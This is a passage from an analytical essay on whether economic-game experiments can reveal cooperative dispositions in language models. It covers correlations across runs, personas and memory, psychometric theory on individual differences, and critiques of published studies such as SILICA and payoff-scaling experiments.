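| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperated) | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.555 | 0.247 |
| Public goods (cooperated) | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.580 | 0.244 |
| Third-party punishment (punished) | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.785 | 0.169 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each model is 0.395 away from the average of the two, GPT-4o above it and o1 below. In the public goods game the distance is 0.38. The between-model covariance is the product, 0.150, and the correlation is

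$$r = \frac{0.395 \times 0.38}{\sqrt{0.247 \times 0.244}} \approx 0.61$$

The same calculation gives 0.38 for the prisoner's dilemma with third-party punishment and 0.37 for public goods with third-party punishment.

A correlation of 0.61 reflects only that o1 cooperates less than GPT-4o in both games, even though it is well above the 0.41 of the original human study and would be highly significant with 200 rows. The difference between the models is already clear from the four cooperation rates. Reshuffling the runs within each model would leave the correlation at about 0.61, while reshuffling them without regard to the model would bring it down to about zero, because answers in the two games are connected only through the model that produced them.

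The size of the correlation also depends on the mix of models. With 190 runs of GPT-4o and 10 of o1, it would be about 0.37 instead of 0.61, even if both models behaved exactly the same as before. A study of people can try to match the proportions in a real population, but there is no obvious population to use when deciding how many runs of each language model to include.

Even the sign of a correlation can depend on the choice of models. GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 runs of second-party punishment, and o1 did so in 4. In a sample of these two models, the correlation between punishing and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.13. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and punished in 79 runs. If it replaces o1 in the sample, the correlation becomes −0.63. A researcher could conclude from the first pair that punishment is nearly unrelated to cooperation, as in people,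 and from the second that cooperative models don't punish.

### Why two models always give one factor

Let $d_k$ be GPT-4o's mean in game $k$ minus the average of the two models' means. In an equal mix of the two models, the covariance between any two games is $d_j d_k$. This matches a one-factor model, which assumes that each correlation is the product of two loadings. The loading of game $k$ is $d_k$ divided by the standard deviation of the game's column. The loadings are 0.79 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.77 for public goods and 0.47 for third-party punishment, and their pairwise products are the three correlations above.

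A single factor therefore accounts for all the expected correlations between any number of games, provided the two models differ at all, because two models are two points and a straight line passes through any two points. One factor would fit just as perfectly if the games were replaced with the length of the replies and the number of commas in them.

$K$ models can differ along at most $K - 1$ independent dimensions. Finding separate factors for cooperation and punishment therefore takes at least three models, and many more in practice, because loadings estimated from a few models change a lot when one model is added or removed. More runs of the same models do not solve this, because they only make each model's average more precise.

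Published work on questionnaires is consistent with this account. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 items about their own habits, such as how often they add disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, with each item in a new conversation. Contreras weighted the runs so that every model counted once, which made the effective sample size 25. Factor analysis of the individual runs and of the 25 models' averages produced almost identical factors, with similarities of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern of loadings. We would expect this if the differences between runs contributed only noise. For a similar reason, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* averages each model's repeated runs before comparing its nine models by where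 their developers are based, so that the nine models are the sample.

A factor between models could still reflect response bias rather than cooperativeness. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyses 74.9 million ratings that 10 models gave to more than 100,000 words. It splits the variance into what the models agree on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's peculiar reactions to particular words, and a residual. The peculiar reactions account for 16.9% of the variance on average. The paper classes the general tendency as bias, but in the games a model would tend to score high whether it had a cooperative disposition or favoured large numbers or the label "Option A". Splitting the variance does not distinguish these cases, so a researcher would still have to swap the labels and sometimes ask how many points to keep instead of how many to give.

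### What other kinds of rows measure

Within a single model, correlations between games can appear only if the instances differ in something besides chance that affects more than one game, and the researcher decides what that is.

| What fills a row | What differs between rows | What a correlation between games measures |
|---|---|---|
| Instance, each game in a separate conversation | Chance | Nothing; the expected value is zero |
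| Instance, all games in one conversation | Chance and the instance's earlier answers | How much one answer affects the next |
| Pooled instances of several models | The model and chance | Differences between models, weakened by noise |
| Model, averaged over many runs | The weights | Differences between models |
| Persona | The description in the prompt | How the model turns a description into choices |
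| Trained variant | The further training | Whether the effects of training spread across games |

**Games in one conversation.** Here the model can see its earlier choices when it makes the next one. Suppose it cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma with probability $p$. In the public goods game that follows, it cooperates with probability $q_1$ if it cooperated before and $q_0$ if it did not. The covariance is

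$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = p(1-p)(q_1 - q_0)$$

With invented values of 0.5 for $p$, 0.8 for $q_1$ and 0.4 for $q_0$, the correlation is 0.41, the same as the average in the original human study, even though every instance was identical when the conversation began. A random draw decided each instance's first answer, and the model then tended to stay consistent with it. Switching the order of the games could change the correlation, since the model might stick to a choice in the prisoner's dilemma more than to one in the public goods game.

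Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two set-ups directly in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, though with questionnaires and other tasks instead of economic games. They asked 11 models how they intended to behave, then tested their behaviour in either the same conversation or a separate one. In one of the four tasks, which measured sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions), the correlation between intended and actual behaviour was 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. For honesty, measured by how the models expressed and revised their confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. With the tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

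The honesty result is consistent with the independence argument, which assumes a fixed prompt and settings. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) across each model's rows. Both conversations in a pair had the same settings, so a system prompt that affected behaviour in both would make their results correlate. Kocielnik and colleagues call this common-cause coupling and distinguish it from context priming, where answering the questionnaire changes the behaviour that follows. Only common-cause coupling resembles a disposition, and researchers cannot tell the two apart if they run all the games in one conversation.

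People also usually play all the games in one sitting, and some may try to be consistent. Researchers can check for this by retesting people months later, as Peysakhovich and his co-authors did. They can't retest an ordinary instance this way, because nothing carries over to a later conversation. The expected retest correlation within one model is zero for the same reason as the correlation between games.

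**Personas.** With a description $d_i$ in the prompt, an instance's score becomes $\mu_k(d_i) + \varepsilon_{ik}$. The average now varies from row to row even though the model is the same, so the games can correlate in separate conversations. If a model cooperates in both games 90% of the time as a generous character and 30% of the time as a selfish one, an equal mix of the two characters gives a correlation of 0.38. Characters who differ only in their taste in music might give zero. The correlation therefore depends on which characters the researcher chooses as well as on the model.

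A correlation between instances also reflects how the model associates behaviours, and those associations can be tidier than the real ones. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) divides the variance in simulated survey respondents' answers into a part that depends on the respondent and a part that does not. For the typical generative language model in the study, questionnaire items had an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.22 among 263 people, but the models' answers separated the questionnaires' subscales less well. An earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), found that subscales distinct in people collapsed into a single direction, while answers to individual items varied only about half as much as people's did. If economic games behave like these questionnaires, cooperation and punishment might merge into one factor of general niceness across personas.

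Personas also do not necessarily connect what a model says with what it does. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their experiment with 30 character descriptions, the models described themselves more consistently across conversations. But nine models had lacked a link between intention and behaviour in separate conversations, and none of them gained one.

Trained variants of a model differ in their weights, so they can all play with the same prompt. A correlation across them therefore cannot come from the model reading the word "generous" in every game. If a researcher trains a copy to give more in all the games, the training guarantees a correlation between them, so finding one is uninteresting. If the researcher trains it only on the dictator game and its contributions to public goods also rise, something in the model must connect the two. This second experiment tests for a shared cause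 more directly than any correlation across existing models, though the size of the correlation would still depend on which variants the researcher made.

### Differences between people and differences within a person

Psychologists face a version of this problem. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden asked what a factor found across many people implies about any one of them. In their example, John takes an intelligence test, and people at his level answer a certain question correctly 70% of the time. This could mean that John has a 70% chance of getting it right, or that 70% of the people at his level always get it right and the other 30% never do. Testing many people once each cannot show which is true. One would have to ask John the same question repeatedly and erase his memory each time, which test theorists call intermediate brainwashing.

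For language models this procedure is routine. GPT-4o's 95% cooperation rate is its probability of cooperating, and this doesn't require assuming that 95 of every 100 instances are cooperative and five are selfish. Comparing an instance to a person is misleading, because a hundred instances are more like one person answering the same question a hundred times with their memory erased in between.

Correlations across people and within one person can also have opposite signs. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives the example of typing. A person who types faster than usual makes more mistakes, but fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because skilled typists are both faster and more accurate. A researcher who knew only the correlation across people might wrongly conclude that a beginner would make fewer mistakes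 by typing faster.

Peter Molenaar set out the general condition in 2004. Results transfer between the group and the individual only if the process is ergodic, which requires that each person's behaviour has no trend over time and that the same statistical model, with the same parameters, describes everyone. Molenaar thought psychological processes would hardly ever meet this condition. Language models clearly fail it because different models have different averages. Repeated runs of one model show no trend, since its weights are fixed, and separate games have zero correlation within each model. But a pooled sample of models can still contain strong correlations that hold within none of them.

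People are less extreme than this, because a mood, such as the one the puppies induced in the German experiment, lasts longer than one game. If a person's mood varies from day to day, their choices in different games will therefore be somewhat correlated. Nothing equivalent carries over between separate conversations with a model unless the researcher puts it in the prompt.

A zero correlation between games within a model does not count against a cooperative disposition. Borsboom and colleagues point out that if a trait is very stable, repeated measurements of the same person should be almost independent, because the trait hardly varies and most of the variation is error. A model with fixed weights would be the limiting case. If GPT-4o had a perfectly constant disposition to cooperate, its instances would show zero correlation between games, just as they would if it had no such disposition.

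By contrast, a strong factor between models can appear without a common mechanism. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which Molenaar and others gave each simulated person their own structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. A simple model with one or two factors still fitted the data across people very well. Likewise, one language model might contribute to a public good because of a general concern for others, and another because it had learned a separate rule for each game. Both could still score as cooperative on the same factor.

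Borsboom and his co-authors go further and argue that such a factor cannot cause an individual's answers. Intelligence may explain why Einstein scored higher than John, but an account of how Einstein solved a number puzzle would mention memory, hypotheses and insight, not intelligence. They contrast this with height, which has the same effect whether we change one person or compare two. Einstein could reach the same shelf as a taller man by wearing platform shoes. In 2015 the philosopher Weinberger objected that a factor which causes anything must cause it within individuals. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited the objection with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

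Experiments on language models can partly address this dispute, because researchers can change a model's weights or internal activity. They cannot raise Einstein's intelligence by a fixed amount and see which answers change. If moving one model along the supposed cooperation factor raises giving in every game, as the differences between models would predict, cooperation is like height in the relevant sense. If it changes giving in only one game, the factor describes how models differ but is a poor guide to how any of them works.

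Researchers disagree about how much to make of data across individuals in the meantime. *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (2009) holds that when the ergodic conditions fail, researchers have to analyse variation within individuals instead. Borsboom and Haslbeck are less strict, noting that the evidence that smoking causes cancer came largely from comparing people, even though cancer develops inside a person. They propose working out what a theory predicts at both levels and rejecting it if it fails at either. This seems the better approach for language models, because a general disposition and a set of separately learned responses could produce the same correlations between models but differ in what happens when one model changes.

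### Instances with a lasting memory

All of this assumes that instances forget. One could reply that an instance with a lasting memory would be much more like a person. If two assistants built on the same model each kept notes on their work and read them at the start of every conversation, their notes would differ after a few months, and their behavior might too. Researchers could then tell them apart and retest each one later.

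The reply is statistically correct. If $h_i$ is the content of assistant $i$'s memory, the assistant's score in game $k$ is $\mu_k(h_i) + \varepsilon_{ik}$. The averages now differ between rows, so the zero result no longer applies. An assistant whose history had made it more generous could give more in every game, even if it played each one in a separate conversation.

A good experiment would start with, say, 200 assistants that had worked for different users. The researcher would copy each memory once for every game, so that playing one game could not influence the next, and run each combination of memory and game several times to average out the noise. No human study can have such a clean design, since people remember the first game when they play the second. Extra copies of a memory would count as repeated measurements of the same assistant, not as additional subjects.

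Assistants with different memories may differ very little in behaviour. Notes about spreadsheets and meetings, for example, might not affect how a model divides 100 points. The results of Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the effect of context depends on the behaviour. For sycophancy, a model's behaviour after the questionnaire had essentially no correlation with its behaviour in a fresh conversation under the same settings (−0.02). For implicit bias, the correlation was 0.98. Memory could therefore create individual differences in behaviour that depends strongly on context, such as sycophancy, but would have much less effect on behaviour that training has fixed.

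The formula for memory is also the same as the one for personas, with a history in place of a description. If the notes include "I always share equally", the assistant may be following them as it would follow a persona. Removing such statements before the test would show whether the rest of its experience matters. Whether they should be removed is debatable, though, because people also have opinions about what sort of person they are, and these probably help make their behavior consistent.

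Another check would be to swap the memory notes of assistants built on two different models. If the generous behaviour moved with the notes, the differences would come from the remembered history, and if it stayed with the model, they would come from the weights. A correlation among assistants that share one model can only reveal the effects of history, because their weights are identical. It would show whether experience can make some assistants consistently more cooperative than others, but not whether training gives different models different cooperative dispositions.

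## Experiments that rerun one model

Most published experiments use ordinary instances without memory and run the same model dozens or hundreds of times with the same prompt. These reruns can show how much a model's answers vary, and whether the answers respond to the payoffs or repeat the known result of a famous experiment. They can't show whether generosity in one game goes with generosity in another, because the expected correlation between separate games is zero.

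### One weighting for every game

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) published the best-known early experiment in *PNAS*, in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They had first set out the method in a preprint, *A Turing Test* (2023). They compared two OpenAI models from March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 88,595 people who had played the same games on a teaching platform. Each model played every role in six games 30 times, in a new session each time. The games were the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the trust game, the public goods game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game that measured risk-taking. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) later ran a series of such games on five families of chatbots.

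GPT-4 was generous by human standards. It gave exactly half as dictator every time and cooperated in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma in 91.7% of sessions, compared with 45.1% of people. Mei and colleagues proposed that one formula could account for its choices across the games:

$$U = b \times \text{own payoff} + (1-b) \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

A player with $b = 1$ is selfish, one with $b = 0$ cares only about the partner, and one with $b = 0.5$ wants the largest combined payoff. For each value of $b$, the researchers calculated the highest utility a player could expect against human partners and measured how far each model's choices fell short of it. Averaged over the games, the squared shortfall was smallest at $b = 0.5$ for both models and at $b = 0.6$ for people.

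A single weight that predicts choices in every game is limited evidence of a general cooperative disposition, because some of the games could hardly have produced any other weight. In the dictator game, a player with $b = 0.5$ gets a utility of 50 from every possible gift, so gifts of \$1 and \$99 both fit this weight perfectly. With any other weight, the player maximizes utility by either keeping everything or giving everything. Anyone who gives an amount in between therefore has a best-fitting weight of exactly 0.5. The same is true of the receiver in the trust game, who also divides a fixed sum.

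The public goods game has this problem too if "partner" means one other player. Each contributed dollar costs the contributor 50 cents and gives every other player 50 cents, so contributing does not change the sum of the two payoffs. Mei and colleagues report payoffs that sum to about 18.1 for people and for both models. Choices in three of the seven roles that involve another player therefore cannot be evidence against a weight of 0.5.

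The weight predicts less well in some roles where its prediction is definite. A sender in the trust game with $b = 0.5$ should send all \$100, because the experimenter triples every dollar, but GPT-4 sent about \$46 on average. In the ultimatum game, the best-fitting weight was 1.0, which is completely selfish. GPT-4 offered half, as it did in the dictator game, but half is also a profitable offer when responders reject low ones. GPT-4 earned about \$46 a game this way, compared with about \$34 for human proposers, so the same choice looks selfish in one game and even-handed in the other. The prisoner's dilemma supports the formula, since cooperating there costs the player money and increases the total.

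Mei and colleagues knew that the formula ignores how a total is divided, and also fitted a version with square roots of the payoffs, which favours equal splits. A weight of 0.5 is a reasonable summary of GPT-4's average behaviour, but it is weak evidence that a single mechanism inside the model produced all the choices.

Even a perfect fit would not establish a cooperation factor, because a factor describes differences between units and GPT-4's weight is one number for one unit. If every person had a weight of exactly 0.5, their choices would be easy to predict from one game to the next, but there would be no cooperative phenotype because nobody would be more cooperative than anybody else. To test for a factor, a researcher would have to estimate the weights of many units in some of the games and check whether the units with lower weights also gave more in the others.

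The paper's comparison with people has a similar limit. For each game, the researchers drew one of the model's choices and one person's choice at random, and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4 did better than a random person in five of the eight roles. Mei and colleagues point out that a chatbot that always gave the most common human answer would win or tie every time. A model can therefore pass even if all its instances answer identically. The researchers describe the variation between a model's sessions as variation within one subject.

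### Answers that hardly vary

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated four of these games with newer models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, collecting 100 valid answers for each decision. GPT-4o accepted an offer of \$1 in all 100 runs of the ultimatum game and gave \$50 in every run of the dictator game. DeepSeek-V3 contributed exactly half of its endowment to the public good every time.

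A correlation involving any of these decisions is undefined. The formula is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\sigma_X \sigma_Y}$$

and if $X$ is the same in every row, both its covariance with $Y$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_X$ are zero, which leaves 0/0. This is different from a correlation of zero. A correlation of zero means that the rows differed on both decisions and the differences were unrelated. With GPT-4o's ultimatum answers, there are no differences to relate to anything. A researcher could drop the constant games and analyse the rest, but those would be the games with the most random noise, and the analysis would leave out the decisions on which the model is most consistent.

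Wang and colleagues summarise the spread by dividing the standard deviation of each decision by the width of its allowed range, then averaging over the five decisions. The average was 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.110 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.218 for Llama-3.1-8B (7B and 8B mean 7 and 8 billion weights), compared with 0.231 for people. The small Llama model therefore varied about as much as a human population, but its variation came only from random token sampling.

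Sampling temperature can explain only part of the uniformity. Wang and colleagues used each developer's default, which is 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3. At that setting, an answer with an 80% chance at temperature 1 has about a 99% chance. But GPT-4o ran at temperature 1, which adds no extra weight to the most likely answer. If GPT-4o had a 3% chance of demanding more than \$1 each time, the chance of a hundred identical replies would be less than 5%.

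More reruns of such a model add almost nothing, since five would have given nearly the same estimate as a hundred. The prompt is a larger source of uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues replaced the free choice of a number with a list of 21 options, the average answer changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. A low standard deviation shows only that a model answers one particular prompt consistently, not that it has a consistent preference.

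### The same game in different units

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested whether scaling the payoffs affects cooperation, although it should make no difference. The experiment covered 12,000 pairs of players from six commercial models, and the main analysis used 10,000 pairs from five of them. In each pair, two instances of the same model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. In the basic version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10.

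The researchers multiplied all four penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. They ran every version in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. A player who cares only about the penalties should play the same way at every scale. None of the models did:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.44 | 0.68 |
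| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.27 | 0.91 |

Grok had both the lowest and the highest rate in the table, so it was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another. A study that ranked these models by cooperativeness would get a different order depending on whether it counted in hundredths or hundreds. The sixth model, an earlier Gemini, varied least, with a range of 0.07.

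The models also changed in different directions. Increases in some offset decreases in others, so the average of the five varied by only 0.15 across the scales, although three of the models each varied by more than that. People respond to stakes too, but the effects are usually modest, go in the same direction within a game and depend on the money being large relative to income, whereas no money was involved here.

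The language of the prompt also mattered. In English, Grok's rate varied by 0.86 across the scales. Within each model, the rate varied about twice as much in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive one. The researchers don't attribute this to language alone, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the outcomes as penalties but then tell the player to maximise a reward.

Each player's prompt also included one line calling it cooperative or selfish, which often had the opposite of the expected effect. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative. Averaged over all scales, Qwen3 cooperated 80% of the time when called selfish and 7% when called cooperative. The researchers suggest that the interrogation story is ambiguous, since a cooperative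 suspect might be one who cooperates with the police. If so, the low rate reflects how Qwen3 understood the word and is weak evidence about its generosity.

In repeated play, for all five models, an instance's own previous move predicted its next move better than its partner's previous move did. Some of this probably comes from the persona line, which stayed the same for all ten rounds. The result is also consistent with the earlier warning that, when an instance plays several games in one conversation, a first choice made partly at random can persist and look like a disposition.

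The experiment doesn't establish why the scale matters. Small decimals may be part of the reason, since most of the change occurred at or below the basic scale, and small decimals are rare in payoff tables and reach the model as different tokens. The story and the persona line stayed the same while the penalties grew, so their influence relative to the penalties may have changed. Differences in how developers train their models could also contribute, and models may have learned a distorted version of human stake effects from text. Whatever the cause, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models work out the incentives, or that they recognise the prisoner's dilemma and repeat a learned answer, because either kind of model would play the same way at every scale.

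### Twelve models compared with human results

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested many more changes of this kind. His benchmark, SILICA, has copies of one model play each other in several games and compares the results with published human figures. He tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 9,115 runs, each either one repeated game or a batch of 50 one-shot games. For most measures, he counted a model as matching people if he could show statistically that its average lay within a preset margin of the human figure, such as 10 percentage points for public goods contributions.

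| Measure | Human figure | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, contributed in round 1 | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, contributed in round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum game, offered | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game, given | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Naming game, group agrees on a name | always | 10 of 12, in most runs |

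The only close match in a cooperation game was the first round of the public goods game, and that resemblance may be superficial. People contribute half on average, but some give everything, some give nothing and many fall in between. Two of the matching models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B, averaged exactly half with no variation between runs. The test compares only averages, so it doesn't detect this difference.

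Human contributions usually fall as the game is repeated. After the first round, contributions rose in seven of the eleven models, stayed the same in three and fell in only one. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that contributes in proportion to what others gave before. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much closer to the human pattern than almost any of the language models.

In the prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. Six of the twelve had the same cooperation rate in every run, to two decimal places. A correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and any other game is therefore undefined for those six, as it was for GPT-4o's ultimatum answers.

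One of the six, Qwen3-4B, is a useful test of the idea that a single weight on other people's payoffs explains a model's choices. It never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and contributed everything in the public goods game, in every run. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a defector gets 1 point by defecting, as does the defector. By cooperating the player gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Leaving aside effects on later rounds, defecting is better only if

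$$1 > 5(1-b), \quad \text{so} \quad b > 0.8$$

In the public goods game, each contributed point costs the contributor 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total. Contributing is better only if

$$1.2(1-b) > 0.6b, \quad \text{so} \quad b < 0.67$$

No value of $b$ satisfies both conditions, so no single weight of this kind can account for Qwen3-4B's behavior in both games, even though the model is perfectly consistent within each.

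### Punishment that lowers contributions

In a second version of the public goods game, players could pay to punish each other after every round, and each point spent removed three points from the target. This option raised contributions in the human experiment that Bin Tareaf uses for comparison. In four of the nine models he could test, it significantly lowered contributions in the final round, by as much as 53% of the endowment, and it had no clear effect in the other five.

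In the median model, players bought punishment in 97% of runs, and the median spending was 2.5 points per player per round. Across eleven models, those that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions (rank correlation −0.84). Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never bought punishment, and their contributions did not change.

The −0.84 correlation describes how contributions in a group change when the group can punish. The human punishment factor concerns individuals, whose willingness to punish is unrelated to how much they give. A population of people could show that factor structure whatever effect punishment had on group contributions, so the correlation isn't evidence about it. The result is more relevant to what punishment means in these models. Contributions might fall because players punish those who contribute, or because punished players retaliate by giving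 less. Total spending can't distinguish these explanations, but either would make it hard to describe the punishment as enforcing a norm of cooperation.

### Changes that should not matter

Bin Tareaf then altered one feature of the experiment at a time. Giving the models new content, such as a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, changed their behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently, such as by showing the history of play as prose or giving the players names instead of letters, did so in 8 of 71.

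Eight is a small number, but some of the effects were large. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, with the same words and payoffs, reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, from 85% of rounds to about 27%, and Llama-3.1's by 40 points. Qwen3-14B's new rate was within the human range, which no model had reached, so a researcher who happened to use the second order could have reported a successful replication.

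Option labels could bias Li and Shirado's results in a similar way, and no number of reruns with one fixed order can reveal such a bias. Swapping the order had no such effect in most of the models, so order is not a general explanation for their cooperation.

Some content changes had even larger effects. A selfish persona ended cooperation entirely in Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B, both of which had cooperated in every round without it. The instruction to reason step by step reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation to about 1% of rounds.

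### Following the payoffs or a remembered result

A model trained on text about the ultimatum game may have learned that people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. If it also rejects such offers, its choices might reflect an aversion to unfair shares or might repeat the known result. The standard game cannot separate these explanations, so Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs to make repeating the known result unprofitable.

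He wrote four versions of each game. The first is the standard one. The second has a new story and new action names but the same payoffs, and the third also changes the numbers. In the fourth, the behavior reported in the human literature is no longer advantageous. For instance, cooperation becomes the better choice for each player in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, and a responder in the ultimatum game receives 40 points for rejecting an offer.

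In this last version, a responder that maximizes points should reject an offer of 35 and collect 40. One that repeats the human pattern should accept it, because 35 is more than a third. Both would reject offers below 30 and accept offers above 40, so only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two. But the proposer was another copy of the same model, and in seven of the nine models examined it never made an offer in that range. A rejection rate calculated from those games could not have shown which pattern the responder followed.

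Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, including 33 and 37, and presented each 20 times in both the standard and the changed game. This gives every model the same decisions and shows the offer, if any, at which it switches from rejecting to accepting.

Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, switched from rejecting offers to accepting them where the payoffs required. It was also the only one trained specifically to reason. It rejected offers up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Bin Tareaf counts two models that moved their threshold part of the way. Two others moved it in the wrong direction, three kept the same threshold in both games, and three had no identifiable threshold in the changed game.

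The behavior of the remaining model, Qwen3-32B, looks most like memorization. It had no threshold in the standard game. When rejection earned 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 fewer points than rejecting would have. That threshold is roughly the same as people's. In the changed prisoner's dilemma, it never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, although defecting no longer earned it more points. This also resembles human play, since people often defect at the end of the standard game because there is no future cooperation left to lose. Three of the ten models that Bin Tareaf could test showed this last-round defection.

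One weakness of the classification is that it assumes a responder who understands the changed game wants only its own points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejecting would have paid 40, and Bin Tareaf counts this as a failure to respond to the situation. But a responder that maximises the two players' total, as Mei and colleagues suggested GPT-4 did, would also accept every offer if the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, because accepting makes a total of 100 points and rejecting makes only 40. Qwen3-8B also cooperated in every round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, contributed everything to the public good and never paid to punish, all of which maximise the total.

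Qwen3-8B could therefore be the most consistently cooperative of the twelve models, or it could be picking whatever answer sounds agreeable. Its cooperation collapsed under the step-by-step instruction, which favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it. A better test would include a game in which the agreeable-sounding choice reduces the total.

Thresholds also matter for the human factor structure because the minimum acceptable offer is one of the original measures of punishment. It measures willingness to pay for punishment only if the responder takes the cost of rejecting into account. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2 rejected nearly every offer in the standard game, so they would score as extreme punishers, even though their choices may not have depended on the payoffs at all.

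Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment is a poor substitute for changing the payoffs to test whether it is copying a known result. Bin Tareaf asked each model, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions, and the answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured. Presumably a model can recognise a game and still not copy the known result, or copy the result without being able to name its source.

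Researchers can also attribute a result to memory when it has another cause. In the naming game, 24 copies of a model meet in pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten. Five models agreed from the first interactions, always on the first name in the list, and Bin Tareaf initially concluded that they were retrieving a known outcome. He then gave each player the list in a different order. The same models still agreed on a name, but only after 75 to 129 interactions, so the instant agreement had come from the shared order of the list.

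### How far the results reach

All twelve models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so SILICA doesn't show how the largest commercial models would behave. Seven of the twelve belong to the Qwen family. The Qwen3 models can optionally reason before answering, but Bin Tareaf switched this off throughout. The step-by-step instruction changed Qwen3-8B's behavior so much that the results with reasoning switched on could be very different. R1-Distill's success also suggests this, but it is only one model, it completed only part of the tests, and it is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger reasoning system.

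The human figures are also limited, because most come from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and the punishment comparison relies on a single experiment. Bin Tareaf worked alone and posted a timestamped analysis plan, not a formal registration, about three hours before the first run. He rates his finding on the formation of conventions as robust and all his others, including those on cooperation and punishment, as exploratory.

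Extending the fixed schedule of offers to larger models would cost little, because each model needs only a few hundred short prompts. The payoff-scaling experiment collected 240,000 decisions from commercial models for less than 160 US dollars.

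## Comparisons of different models on the same games

Models differ in their average behaviour, so comparing them can show whether the ones that give more in one game also give more in others. Li and Shirado's study appears to be the closest equivalent of the 2014 human study with models as the units. It covers eight configurations, two each from the OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic model families. In each pair, one model answers directly and the other reasons step by step before answering.

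Li and Shirado studied how reasoning affects cooperation and did not report correlations between games. The correlations below come from applying the standard formula to the averages in their results, with each configuration as one row.

| Model | Dictator: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
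| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game is 0.99. Giving in the dictator game correlates at 0.35 with the prisoner's dilemma and 0.46 with the public goods game. The three correlations average 0.60, well above the 0.41 that Peysakhovich and his co-authors found in people.

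Most of that average comes from two nearly identical games. In both, the model either gives away all 100 points or keeps them, and the wording is almost the same, including the label of the cooperative choice. Their correlation of 0.99 is more like the result of asking the same question twice than evidence of one trait in two situations. Among people, who played more varied versions, the correlation between these two games was only 0.13.

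The dictator game is a better test because it differs from the other two games, and the models are much less consistent on it. DeepSeek-V3 gives away almost exactly half of its points as dictator but cooperates in only 3% of prisoner's dilemmas. A player who wants equal outcomes and expects others to keep their points would do much the same. A dictator's partner starts with nothing, so giving half makes the two equal. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players start with 100 points and stay equal if both keep them.

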